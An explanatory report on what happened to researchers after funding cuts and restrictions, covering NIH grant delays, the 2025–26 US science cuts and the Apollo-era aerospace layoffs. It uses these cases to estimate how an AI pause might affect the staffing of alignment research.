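# What happened to researchers whose fields were defunded or restricted, and what it suggests for alignment research during an AI pause

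## What counts as losing a researcher, and how can it be measured?

When a research field loses its funding or its permission to work, some of its researchers change subject, some leave research, and some move to a country where the work continues. A few of those who leave later come back. If governments or companies stopped frontier AI development for a year or more, AI safety researchers might also leave their field or lose their skills.

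Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems more capable. The same companies employ both kinds of researcher, often to work on the same models. An AI pause is a temporary halt or cap on developing AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Supporters of a pause often argue that it would give alignment research time to catch up. They assume that alignment researchers would keep working in the meantime.

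In December 2026, an industry-wide pause was still only a proposal, and people in the field disagreed about it. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, while the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban meant "an exhaustive surveillance state". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for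 slowing development deliberately. Their statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The length of a pause matters a good deal for staffing, because a team with enough savings for three months could not last five years.

### Losing the pay and losing the work

A funding shock is a sudden, large fall in the money available to a field whose work remains legal. A research restriction is a rule that forbids certain work, or forbids paying for it from certain funds. Both can drive researchers out of a laboratory, but after a funding shock a researcher may still do the same experiments for anyone willing to pay her. Bridge funding, which is temporary money that keeps a team employed between two longer grants or programmes, can help her do so. It cannot help under an outright ban,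 because the laboratory may not lawfully do the work even if it has the money. Restrictions on the source of funds are an intermediate case. If the state refuses to pay for a line of work but leaves it legal, a laboratory with a rich private donor can continue, but for a laboratory without one the rule has the same effect as a funding shock.

During an AI pause, alignment researchers could lose their pay, their ability to do research, both or neither. Companies that lost revenue might cut staff, and a limit on training new models might also cover alignment experiments. Alternatively, budgets might hold and existing models might remain available to study.

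### Four things that can happen to one person

Suppose a researcher named Irene works for a company in San Francisco, testing whether language models behave differently when given signs that someone is watching. A pause begins and her team shuts down.

Exit means that a specialist stops doing research in any field, as Irene would if she took a job maintaining a bank's payments software. Redirection means that she still does research and publishes, but on a different subject, such as analysing drug trials for a hospital. Emigration means that she continues the same or similar work in another country. If Irene moved to Singapore, where the pause does not apply, and ran the same tests there, she would still be working in the field even though California had lost her. Return means that a specialist who left the field resumes work in it, as Irene would if she quit the bank after two years and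 went back to testing models. Which of these she does depends partly on her outside option, the best alternative job she could take, counting pay, location and interest.

In another version, Irene stays at her company but joins the team preparing a more capable model for when the pause ends. Alignment research has lost her to capabilities research. This loss is hard to count because her employer and salary are the same, and payroll records would show her as retained.

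No single kind of record separates these outcomes. Publication databases cover the most people. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, used one to follow scientists in 38 countries. They treated the end of publishing as the end of a scientific career because no employment data exist on that scale. They acknowledge the limits of this approach, quoting an earlier author's remark that "exit from science is a slippery concept". Their measure counts a scientist who moves to a firm that publishes nothing as having left science, even if she does research every day. This is a serious defect for studying alignment research, much of which is done inside companies and is either published outside journals or not published at all.

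The results also depend on how long a gap in publishing counts as leaving. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) counts a researcher as having left after five years without a publication. Under this rule, someone who publishes nothing for four years and then resumes is counted as neither leaving nor returning. A whole team could therefore disperse during a two-year AI pause and regroup afterwards without the data recording any departures. If the team never regrouped, the loss could not be confirmed until five years after its last paper.

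Tax records are better for tracking employment but worse for tracking location. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used confidential US earnings records and classed people with no earnings from a US employer or self-employment as "nonemployed in the US". That label would apply to Irene whether she was in Singapore or at home in Oakland looking after a baby. To distinguish these cases, they checked who appeared in the 2020 census. They also linked the same people to a database of biomedical papers to find out who was still doing research. Most historical cases have no comparable data.

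### Four ways to get the number wrong

Reports of a brain drain tend to name the people who left. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*, for example, describes a researcher whom a French recruitment programme brought over from the United States. Such stories show that some researchers emigrate, but not what share of a field leaves, because they don't report how many researchers the field had. Ten emigrants would be a quarter of a field of 40 but only one in 400 of a field of 4,000.

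Even a complete count of departures has to be compared with the right total. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health fields left US federal jobs in 2025. They made up 3% of all federal workers who left that year, and 14% of the people with such doctorates the government employed at the end of 2024. Only the 14% helps measure how much expertise the government lost. It doesn't measure how many people left research, because a chemist who moved from a federal agency to a university is among the 10,109. The share of labs that lost someone can also be much larger than the share of people lost. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a survey in which 13% of researchers with federal health funding said their labs had lost people to other countries. If 100 labs have eight members each and 13 of those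 labs lose one person each, the loss is 13 people out of 800, or under 2%.

Considering leaving a country is different from leaving it, and after the US government began cutting science funding in early 2025, different organisations measured different stages between the two. In a *Nature* poll reported by Eos, 75.3% of 1,600 respondents were considering leaving the country, though people considering it had more reason than others to respond. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists for *Before the Exodus* and found that the share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points. Applying for a job abroad is closer to leaving than considering it, and AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* cites an analysis in which US-based scientists sent 32% more applications abroad in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier.

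Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, tracks actual moves using an annual survey of where new physics PhDs are living in the winter after their degree. The share living abroad rose from about 16% to about 29% in one year among non-citizens, and from about 5% to almost 12% over two years among US citizens. These increases are large against a 30-year baseline and in the same direction as the polls, but both shares are still far below three in four. The groups differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of how far talk of leaving exceeds actual departures, but the poll would have been a very poor forecast.

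Some of the people who leave a field after a cut would have left anyway, because science loses many entrants even in ordinary years. Of the 142,776 scientists in Kwiek and Szymula's data who began publishing in 2000, about 30% had stopped within five years and nearly half within ten. At that rate, if 300 people enter a field just before a cut and 120 have stopped publishing five years later, about 90 would have stopped without the cut, and the cut accounts for perhaps 30.

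The comparison has to match people by career stage, because newcomers leave fastest. In the same data, those who had lasted ten years had only a little over a one-in-five chance of stopping in the next five. Applying the newcomers' rate to a field full of senior people would hide a real loss. Tham and colleagues found the same background movement in job records. Among people whose laboratories had no gap in funding, the share not working in the United States rose from 4.2% in the year before a grant expired to 12.3% five years after.

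A field's output also doesn't show whether its original researchers stayed. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who publish 100 papers a year. Their funding stops and 60 of them leave. When the money comes back, the field hires 60 newcomers, and after some years it again publishes 100 papers a year. Output has fully recovered, but only 40 of the original researchers remain. Growth can hide this kind of turnover on a very large scale. About 68,000 of the scientists who started in 2000 had stopped publishing within ten years, while Kwiek and Szymula count 232,843 who started in 2010 alone.

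Whether this turnover matters depends on how much of what the departed researchers knew was written down. Unwritten know-how, called tacit knowledge, passes mainly between people who work together. If the 60 left before the newcomers arrived, some of it may have gone with them, and a count of papers would not show the loss.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to separate the effect of a cut from ordinary turnover is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The simplest version needs four numbers. In this invented example, two fields each have a fixed list of specialists, drawn up several years before one of the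 fields lost its funding. The table gives the share of each list still working in its field.

| | One year before the cut | Five years after the cut |
|---|---:|---:|
| Field that lost its money | 90% | 60% |
| Similar field that kept its money | 92% | 80% |

The affected field fell by 30 percentage points, and the unaffected one by 12. The estimate of the cut's effect is the difference between the two changes:

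(60 − 90) − (80 − 92) = −30 − (−12) = −18 percentage points.

A plain before-and-after comparison would have given 30 points, and a comparison of the two fields after the cut would have given 20. The estimate of 18 allows the fields to start at different levels, but it assumes that without the cut, the affected field would also have lost 12 points. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If the affected field was already going out of fashion and would have lost 20 points anyway, the cut caused a loss of only 10, and the estimate is nearly double the true effect. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because they can't observe the same field without the cut, but they can check whether the two fields moved together in the years before it.

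Anticipation can make the effect look smaller than it was. If rumours of the cut had already driven people out, so that the affected field's 90% would otherwise have been 95%, the true fall is 35 points and the true effect 23. Baker and colleagues note that the effect should then be measured from the announcement. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the cut. Specialists who lose their posts may take jobs in the neighbouring field and crowd out some of its own people, which increases that field's losses and makes the cut look milder than it was.

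Finally, the estimate is an average for the people the cut affected, so applying it to another profession, with different employers and outside options, takes a separate argument. The effect of a worldwide AI pause would itself be hard to estimate, because there would be no unaffected alignment researchers to compare with.

### The cases

| Case | Date | Money or work lost | Duration | Kind of data |
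|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between grants from the US National Institutes of Health | 2005–2018 | Renewal money that arrived late | More than 30 days; median 88 days | Linked grant, tax, census and publication records (Tham and colleagues) |
| Apollo layoffs | Late 1960s to early 1970s | NASA budgets and contracts for the Moon programme | Lasting | Employment counts; surveys of laid-off engineers |
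| Superconducting Super Collider | 1993 | A particle accelerator under construction in Texas | Permanent | Staff numbers, interviews, press reports |
| US limits on stem-cell funding | 2001 | Federal money for work on newer human embryonic stem-cell lines | Over seven years | Publication records; surveys of scientists |
| Lighthill report | 1973 | British public money for much of AI research | About ten years | Official papers, memoirs, histories; few head-counts |
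| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 1974–1975 | Certain gene-splicing experiments, by voluntary agreement | Under a year | Participants' accounts; histories |
| US pause on "gain-of-function" virus research | 2014–2017 | Federal money for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous | About three years | Grant and publication records |
| Soviet collapse | 1991 | State salaries and budgets for science | Most of the 1990s | Publication, grant and migration records |

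## Does a short gap in funding push research staff out?

Of the cases in the table, the late renewals of National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants involved the smallest loss of money and are the best documented. The NIH is the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Its standard grant, the R01, supports a laboratory for four or five years, after which the laboratory's head has to apply for a renewal. A biomedical scientist generally needs an R01 to run her own laboratory. The grant also pays many of her staff, such as technicians, graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who hold temporary posts).

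Renewals often come late, sometimes for reasons outside the laboratory's control, such as a late federal budget or a government shutdown. Even in an ordinary year, an NIH award takes 8 to 20 months to come through, according to slides that Tham and colleagues presented in July 2024. They quote David Cheresh, a prominent cancer researcher in San Diego, who said that the NIH's uncertainty affected his willingness to hire.

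To measure what a delay does to staff, Tham and colleagues compared people in laboratories whose grants were renewed more than 30 days after expiring with people in laboratories whose grants were renewed within 30 days. They left out laboratories that the NIH turned down for good. Those laboratories are probably weaker on average, so their staff might have been leaving already, and including them would have mixed the effect of a delay with the effect of working in a failing laboratory. Some bias may remain, because a laboratory that fails at its first attempt to renew and succeeds at its second also has a gap, and its staff turnover may already have been rising.

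The study identified staff from university records of who was paid from each grant, and linked them to the tax, census and publication records described earlier. It therefore includes technicians and students who are never named on a paper and would be missing from a publication database.

### Three more people in every hundred

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points. This was a relative increase of about 40%, from a low starting point.

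Of 100 people whose laboratory gets its renewal on time, about four are not working in the United States in the year before the grant expires. Five years after it expires, the number is about 12, an increase of eight from ordinary turnover. With a late renewal, it would be about 15, an increase of 11. The large percentage comes from comparing the extra three people with the ordinary increase of eight, of which they are roughly 40%, but they are only 3% of the staff. A laboratory with eight employees would have about a one-in-four chance of losing somebody because of the gap. That might still be a serious loss if nobody else could run a particular instrument.

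About half of the extra people do not appear in the 2020 census, which suggests they left the country for good. Among trainees (graduate students and postdocs), the share was about 70%. The census misses some people who live in the United States, but there is no obvious reason it would miss more of them from laboratories with late grants.

People who left US employment because of a funding delay were also about 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most of those who went abroad probably didn't continue the same research there. A postdoc who goes home to Seoul and takes a job in a bank, for example, has left research as well as the US. A few may have joined companies that publish nothing, but the data can't identify them.

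People who stayed in US jobs earned 20% less than their counterparts from laboratories with no gap, and pay fell most among trainees and other non-faculty staff. If the delay had mainly prompted people to take better jobs that were already open to them, their pay should have risen.

### Who leaves, and how soon

Trainees and contract staff leave first. Tham and colleagues found no effect on faculty, whose employers usually keep them on between grants. A postdoc's contract has an end date, and she expects to look for another job within a few years anyway. If she is foreign, her right to stay in the country may depend on her job, which could help explain why so many of the trainees went abroad.

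Laboratories with several grants showed no effect either. Their heads could presumably move a technician onto another grant for two months, in effect providing bridge funding from inside the laboratory. One question in the July 2024 slides is whether universities could provide more insurance against funding gaps. Foreign donors tried something similar for Soviet scientists in the 1990s, on a much larger scale.

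Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share of people not working in the United States by 4.5 percentage points, while gaps of more than 90 days raised it by only 1.1 points, which is too small to tell apart from zero. This is hard to explain, since longer gaps should do more damage. Perhaps laboratory heads who expect a long wait find other money, while those who expect the grant any day do not. The difference may also be partly noise, because splitting the sample leaves fewer people in each group. The result gives no support to the idea that damage builds up month by month, or that a gap of a few weeks is too short to matter, but it is not strong enough evidence to conclude that long gaps are harmless.

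Every laboratory in the study got its funding back, but the staff who had left did not return. Grant totals alone would show only a brief dip followed by a full recovery. Once the grant was renewed, the head of the laboratory could fill the empty post, but in many cases would have had to train somebody new. A three-month AI pause could end the same way, with the budgets of alignment teams restored and some of their junior members gone.

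The effect on the whole workforce is modest. Funding delays account for about 5% of the cases in the data in which research staff were not working in the United States. According to the slides, the effect of one delay is about a third the size of the effect of motherhood on the employment of women with doctorates in biology.

The estimate has been fairly stable across versions. *The Effect of Funding Delays on the Research Workforce* (Cheng, Perlman and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft by the same four economists, put the effect at 2.5 points, and the July 2024 slides repeat the findings of the February 2024 paper. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists no journal version of Tham and colleagues, so the study is probably best treated as a careful working paper that has not yet passed a journal's peer review.

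### When a whole field loses money

A late renewal affects only one laboratory, but Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied cuts to whole fields, though narrow ones. The US government divides its research spending into programmes such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research". They found 61 programmes in which spending fell by at least 40% in a single year and later returned to its old level, and compared them with 210 that never had such a fall. The sample contained about 1,300 researchers who had drawn most of their funding from a programme that was later cut, and about 16,700 who had not. All worked at one of 22 US universities at some point between 2001 and 2017.

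Looking only at temporary cuts makes the parallel trends assumption easier to believe, because a field whose money returns within a few years was probably not already in decline. Many of these cuts had little to do with the science and were political, as when Congress earmarked funds for something else and an agency had to find savings. Babina and colleagues also found no sign that funding in the affected programmes was falling before the cut.

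Spending in the affected programmes fell by about half and returned to its old level in less than three years, but, as with the late renewals, the money did not return to all of the same researchers. Those who had depended on the programmes saw their federal funding fall by about 28% on average, and it stayed down over the five years the study covered.

The cuts also reduced the chance that an affected researcher worked at a university by about 30%, or some 15 percentage points, since about half of the sample held university jobs in an average year. This fall is not comparable with the 3 points for late renewals, because a graduate student who leaves the university to become a chemist at a drug company is still doing research in the United States. Babina and colleagues found no significant effect on pay, whereas Tham and colleagues found a fall of 20%. The difference may come from the samples,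 since Babina's study covers many kinds of science and Tham's covers only biomedical laboratories with a single main grant.

Publications fell by about 15%, and the missing papers tended to be the kind of basic research that other scientists cite most. This estimate is weaker than the others because the year-by-year figures are noisy and the publication database covers only biomedicine.

Many researchers found other funders. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%, though researchers' total funding still fell by 14%. Their chance of being named on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, from a base of about one in 400, while their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80%, from a similarly low base. The extra patents tended to be lower quality. In over 40% of cases where a private company owned a patent, that company had paid for the research.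 These people had stayed in research, but a different sponsor now had a say in what they worked on and who could use it. For alignment research, where much of the private money comes from the companies that build the models, such a shift might matter as much as researchers leaving.

Researchers with a recent award showed none of these effects, presumably because they had enough time left on their grants to wait until the programme recovered. A second grant protected the staff of the larger NIH laboratories in a similar way.

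The two studies are not fully independent, because Elisabeth Perlman and Joseph Staudt worked on both, and both use university payment records linked to the same kind of census data. Both found that a temporary funding shock can have a lasting effect on the people exposed to it.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the second Trump administration began cancelling research grants already under way. Within a few months the website Grant Watch had counted at least $2.5 billion in cancelled grants, according to *America is on the precipice of an academic brain drain*, an *Economist* article in Hindustan Times. By October 2026 the administration had cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants, according to another tracker cited in *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The report gives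 no separate figure for research grants.

The administration has also proposed cuts that need Congress's approval. Its 2026 budget would have cut the NIH by nearly 40% and the National Science Foundation, the other large federal funder of university science, by 52%. *The Economist* projected that more than 80,000 researchers could lose their jobs if Congress approved the cuts.

Much of the early evidence was about scientists' intentions. In *Nature*'s reader poll of March 2025, three quarters of the self-selected respondents were considering leaving the US. Stem-cell scientists answered similar questions about moving abroad after the US limited their funding in 2001.

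The survey of young biomedical scientists by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur has a different weakness, which is that no one had asked these people about their plans before the cuts. According to the Los Angeles Times, which describes what appears to be the same survey, it compared people's current plans with their memory of how they had felt six months earlier. People who are alarmed now may remember having been more settled than they were, though the fall of about 20 points is probably too large for faulty memory to explain all of it.

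In early 2025, US-based researchers were applying for more posts abroad, while applications from foreigners for research jobs in the United States fell by about a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times article. The grant-writing company Granted AI reports that 169 US-based researchers applied for the European Research Council's early-career grants in 2026, up from 60 in 2024. The number nearly tripled but is still very small, and most applicants do not win a grant.

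### How many have actually gone?

Nobody knows how many scientists have left the United States because of the cuts, and the Los Angeles Times says there is no way to quantify the change nationally. The physics survey described earlier, which found new PhDs leaving at the highest rate in 30 years, is probably the best measure of actual moves, but it covers only recent graduates in one subject.

Foreign recruitment schemes publish the names or numbers of the people they hire, and the numbers are small. According to Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *Why are leading researchers leaving American universities for China and Europe?*, France's programme, Choose France for Science, had recruited 46 researchers by July 2026, 89% of them (about 41) from US institutions, and China attracted 85 American scientists in 2025. These schemes aim at established researchers, so each recruit may take a whole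 line of research with them. Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2025, left Berkeley for Tsinghua University in Beijing the following year. But counts of recruits leave out everyone who moved without a special programme, including most of the postdocs. A business coalition found that more than half of US states have lost scientists to such programmes, but this is even less useful for estimating the total, because one departure from each of 26 states would make it true.

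Some scientists would have gone abroad without any cuts. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) puts the long-run share in its title.

The federal government's own staff records are much more complete, and are the source of the earlier figure that 14% of its scientists with doctorates left in 2025. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*, which summarises an analysis by the journal *Science*, reports that more than 1,100 of them left the NIH that year, against 421 in 2024. The National Science Foundation had a net loss of 205, or 40% of its doctoral staff. Across 14 research agencies, 11 people with doctorates left for every one who joined. Those who left did not necessarily leave research.

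Most of the people who left federal jobs retired or resigned, and relatively few were formally laid off. The late NIH grants mainly drove out people at the start of their careers, but a larger and longer shock can also lead older scientists to retire early and professors to move elsewhere. James Letts and Maria Maldonado, married biologists at the University of California, Davis, had to lay off a staff scientist while they waited for stalled funding, and later left for Monash University in Australia. *Existential dread* (2026) found concerns about funding and job security among undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and associate professors in physics departments, but these concerns do not show that the professors will leave.

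Money is also only one of the reasons people give for leaving. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist who moved from Santa Barbara to the University of Helsinki, had worried about school safety and gun violence before her colleagues' grants began to stall. Finland then offered her five years of guaranteed funding, worth about $3 million. Matthias Doepke, an economist who left Northwestern University for London, says he moved because of the result of the 2024 election. Foreign researchers have had to worry about their visas. The late-renewal study could isolate the effect of a funding gap because other changes affected both groups of laboratories alike. There is no such comparison for 2025, when almost every US scientist faced the same politics, so the rise in departures can't all be attributed to the cuts.

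Over time, admitting fewer doctoral students may matter more than losing existing researchers. Major research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, according to admissions data from the Association of American Universities. Students who are never admitted aren't counted as scientists who left. Scientists told the Associated Press that the full effect on American research could take a decade or longer to appear.

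## Where did aerospace engineers go after the Apollo layoffs?

The American cuts of 2025 are too recent to show where most people end up, but the aerospace layoffs of around 1970 happened long enough ago to do so. Several agencies and researchers tried at the time to find out what became of the engineers. Many of the engineers had worked on Apollo, the NASA programme that first landed people on the Moon, in July 1969.

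According to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, aerospace companies employed just over a million Americans in 1971, more than 25% fewer than three years earlier, a loss of at least 330,000 jobs. Green (1972), in *Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises*, cites a Battelle research institute survey which found that NASA's contractors laid off about 40,000 people because of the agency's cutbacks between mid-1966 and mid-1970, 17,400 of them in the final year. The two periods overlap only partly, but most of the lost jobs must have had causes other than Apollo's wind-down.

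*Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*, a 1973 review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, lists the main causes of the aerospace job losses. From 1968 the Department of Defense, the industry's biggest customer, cut its spending, and the withdrawal from Vietnam led to further cuts. Airlines ordered fewer planes because of the recession. In 1971 Congress cancelled the supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde. Boeing, which was to build it, expected to have 29,500 employees around Seattle by the end of that year, down from 44,000. An engineer whose Apollo contract ended would normally have tried another aerospace company, but those companies were all cutting staff too.

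Other professions were not hiring much either. Hall (1971), in *The Market for Professional and Technical Workers*, estimated how much of the unemployment among professionals, including teachers and health workers as well as engineers, was due to the recession. In the recession of 1960–61, their unemployment rate had stayed at about 0.31 times the rate for the whole labour force. In early 1971 the overall rate was 5.9%, so the same ratio would have put the rate for professionals at about 1.8%, but it was 3.2%. The recession could therefore account for 208,000 of the 362,000 unemployed professionals, but not the other 154,000.

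The split is rough, because the 0.31 comes from a single earlier recession. Defence and space cuts also accounted for only part of the 154,000. Hall estimated that the supply of professionals was growing by about 500,000 a year, while the number of jobs had stopped growing. Schools were adding fewer teachers because the school-age population was growing more slowly. The federal government employed 101,700 scientists and engineers in mid-1970, down from 108,500 a year earlier. Only health care was still adding professional jobs quickly, and few aerospace engineers could move into it without years of training.

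### Kennedy Space Center

At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which launched the Apollo missions, the cuts began before the first Moon landing. *The Impact of the Apollo Slowdown on KSC*, part of the launch site history *Moonport*, describes a warning that the centre's director, Kurt Debus, gave local leaders in April 1969. He said NASA would launch three Apollo missions a year instead of five, and the workforce would fall from 23,500 to 18,500 by mid-1970.

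Debus thought ordinary turnover would account for most of the job cuts, since contractors at the site lost between 14% and 25% of their staff in a normal year. At those rates, a hiring freeze would have reduced the workforce by roughly 3,000 to 5,000 people, but the centre lost more than 7,000.

Ware's (1973) doctoral thesis at Georgia State University, *An Analysis of the Validity of Commercial Industry Employment Barriers*, gives yearly figures for the local industries that employed aerospace engineers. The figures cover more people than the space centre, and Ware estimated that about a quarter of those people were engineers or scientists.

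| Year | Workforce at Kennedy Space Center | Jobs in local industries that employed aerospace engineers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1968 | 26,000 (peak) | 41,700 |
| 1969 | 23,500 (spring) | 38,900 |
| 1970 | 16,235 (mid-year) | 31,600 |
| 1971 | no figure | 27,300 |
| 1972 | no figure | 26,400 |

The space programme had provided over 40% of the jobs in the surrounding county, yet local unemployment never rose above 6.5%, partly because people left. The contractors tried hard to transfer their staff, and many of the Apollo team found jobs in other parts of the country. Within two years, retired people had moved in and steadied the housing market. The unemployment rate covers only those who stayed and were looking for work, so it doesn't measure how many of those who left were still engineers.

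NASA's own employees at the centre did much better than the contractors' staff. Their number fell by 17%, from 2,920 to 2,425, by the end of the programme. NASA had hired contractors partly to avoid having too many civil servants when Apollo ended. But government jobs were not always safe. When NASA closed its Electronics Research Center, it could place no more than a tenth of the staff elsewhere in the agency.

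### How many engineers were out of work?

The unemployment rate for American engineers rose from 0.7% in 1968 to 2.9% in 1971. Among aerospace engineers it was 5.3% in late 1971, according to Kathleen Naughton's "Characteristics of Jobless Engineers" (Bureau of Labor Statistics journal, October 1972), which Ware cites.

J.G. (1973), in *Engineering Unemployment*, reprinted a table from the same article in the radical magazine *Science for the People*. The row for 1971 lists 24,000 unemployed engineers and an unemployment rate of 2.9%, but 24,000 would have been only about 2%. J.G.'s total for the engineering labour force that year implies 34,000 unemployed, which fits the 2.9% rate, so the 24,000 is probably a misprint.

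J.G. thought the true rate was at least twice as high, and blamed the survey behind the official figure. The Engineers' Joint Council, working under a government contract, had polled about 100,000 members of engineering societies. According to J.G., these societies were full of managers and officials, and most working engineers did not join them. Ware counts 59,200 engineers in what seems to be the same survey. If it is the same, about four in ten did not reply. People who had lost their jobs may have been less likely to keep up their membership or to answer, though some may have been more eager to do so. The survey dates from 1971 and could hardly have produced the table's figures for 1967 to 1970, so this criticism probably does not apply to every row.

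The table also shows that the engineering labour force shrank by 33,000 between 1969 and 1971. J.G. argued that it should have grown, because colleges were still producing engineers and others were still arriving from abroad. J.G. thought the missing engineers had become salesmen, handymen and shopkeepers, and the bureau no longer counted them as engineers. Some had presumably retired. But about as many were missing as were officially unemployed, so a study that looked only at unemployment could have overlooked about half the loss.

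Other critics went further. Ephraim Weiss of the Association of Technical Professionals, quoted by Ware, thought 10% was a realistic unemployment rate for scientists and engineers.

### The government's reemployment programme

In April 1971, soon after the supersonic transport project was cancelled, President Nixon approved the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment programme. The Department of Labor estimated that 75,000 to 100,000 aerospace and defence engineers, scientists and technicians were out of work. It allocated $42 million over two years and expected to place about 40,000 people in jobs and give about 30,000 people money for travelling to interviews, moving house or retraining.

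By March 1973, 50,424 people had registered, and the department reported that it had helped 29,855 of them find work. GAO thought this number was too high because local offices had claimed placements for people who had never registered, and often had no evidence that they had helped the people they counted. The error may have been large, judging by figures Green collected in California a year earlier. Of about 9,000 people registered there, the programme had placed 1,316 and another 2,651 had found jobs on their own, so counting both groups would have tripled the number of placements.

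Payments are easier to check than placements, and here the programme fell well short.

| Type of help | People expected | People helped by March 1973 | Budget | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel to interviews | 10,000 | 4,594 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| Moving costs | 10,000 | 1,819 | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 | $25 million | $5.6 million |
| Total | 30,000 | 10,365 | $40 million | $7.6 million |

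The problem was a lack of jobs rather than money, since four fifths of the $40 million was still unspent. The local offices mostly looked for openings in the same cities that had just lost their aerospace work. One office in Los Angeles contacted about 180 employers, found 316 openings and sent 1,025 people to apply, but only 26 got jobs. Other agencies were sending candidates to the same employers, some of which only wanted a list of names for later.

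Retraining did not always lead to a job. GAO traced 20 people who had trained to teach high-school mathematics and found that two were teaching it and eight were unemployed. A large school district in the same county had 25 vacancies for mathematics teachers, but the local office did not know about them.

One small scheme did much better. The National Society of Professional Engineers identified industries that were likely to need engineers, such as pollution control and health care, and then ran courses for them. Of the 329 people who enrolled, 302 had jobs by January 1973, most in the work they had trained for. GAO had no comparison group, and the courses may have attracted the people easiest to employ, but it seems sensible to find out where jobs are likely to be before choosing what to teach.

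### Why engineers were hard to place

Many of the engineers who lost their jobs early put off looking for new ones because they hoped their old employers would rehire them. Green found the same attitude among unemployed aerospace professionals in California, who believed the government would eventually start new programmes that needed them. Waiting was a gamble in 1970 because nobody had promised to restart any programmes. Alignment researchers would have better reason to wait during an AI pause with a fixed end date, if they could afford to.

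Most of those who took a new job had to accept less pay. The typical person in the programme was between 35 and 54, had spent 11 to 20 years in a narrow speciality, and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Early figures showed an average cut of about $2,500, or roughly a fifth of a salary in the middle of that range. This was more than the managers, engineers and other professionals in the Battelle survey had said they would accept. They had earned $14,358 on average and were willing to work in the same area for $12,878, a cut of about a tenth.

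Officials had also assumed that aerospace workers would go wherever there was work, as they had in the past. But a private employment agency told GAO that about half of its roughly 1,000 unemployed engineers and technicians refused to move. It had about 800 suitable openings but placed only 10% to 20% of the applicants. The Department of Labor found people especially unwilling to leave California and Florida.

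This seems to contradict what happened at Kennedy Space Center, where so many did leave, but the two accounts may describe different people. Engineers whose contractors transferred them from Florida to another site had a definite job in their own industry and would never have registered with the programme. Those who did register were more often people with no such offer. An engineer who moved might also have had to sell a house in a town where many of her neighbours were selling theirs.

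Some employers were reluctant to hire middle-aged people, and some suspected that an aerospace engineer would treat any other job as a stopgap and return to aerospace as soon as the industry recovered.

### Did they go back to aerospace?

In the Battelle survey, published in May 1971, a third of the laid-off workers had found permanent new jobs. Of these, 17.7% were back in aerospace, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. Another 23% were in other kinds of manufacturing, 24% in shops and services, 9% in government, and the rest in other occupations, including teaching and farming. Only about a third of the people surveyed had been professionals, so the figures are a poor guide to where engineers went. They also come from the worst of the slump, when aerospace companies were hiring very few people.

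Ware's survey is later and covers only engineers and scientists. He obtained names from aerospace companies around Huntsville, Alabama; Cape Kennedy, Florida; and Atlanta, though several companies refused to release any. His questionnaire reached 614 people, and 389 (63%) replied. Of the respondents, 38 were still waiting for their layoff to take effect and 351 had already left, nearly all since the start of 1971.

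Of the 351, 71% had a job when they replied. Most had been unemployed, for an average of 19 weeks. Among the 191 who were working outside aerospace, about three quarters found the new job at least as satisfying as the old one, and just over half found it much better. People who were doing badly may not have wanted to fill in a questionnaire, so the true picture was probably worse. The survey also doesn't show how many had stayed in research, because a job outside aerospace could mean designing pumps or selling insurance.

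Ware asked former aerospace engineers whether they had been offered another aerospace job. Of the 138 who had, 63 accepted and 75 refused. He concluded that most would not return, but a 46% to 54% split in so small a group is too close to even to show that. When he asked about a hypothetical offer, 47% said they would refuse, 9% would accept without reservations, and 44% would accept on conditions, usually that the job was permanent. People under 35 refused more often than average, and people without a degree were more likely to accept.

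Of the 351 who had left, only 63 (18%) accepted an offer, mainly because 213 did not receive one. To get its specialists back, a field has to be hiring while they are still interested.

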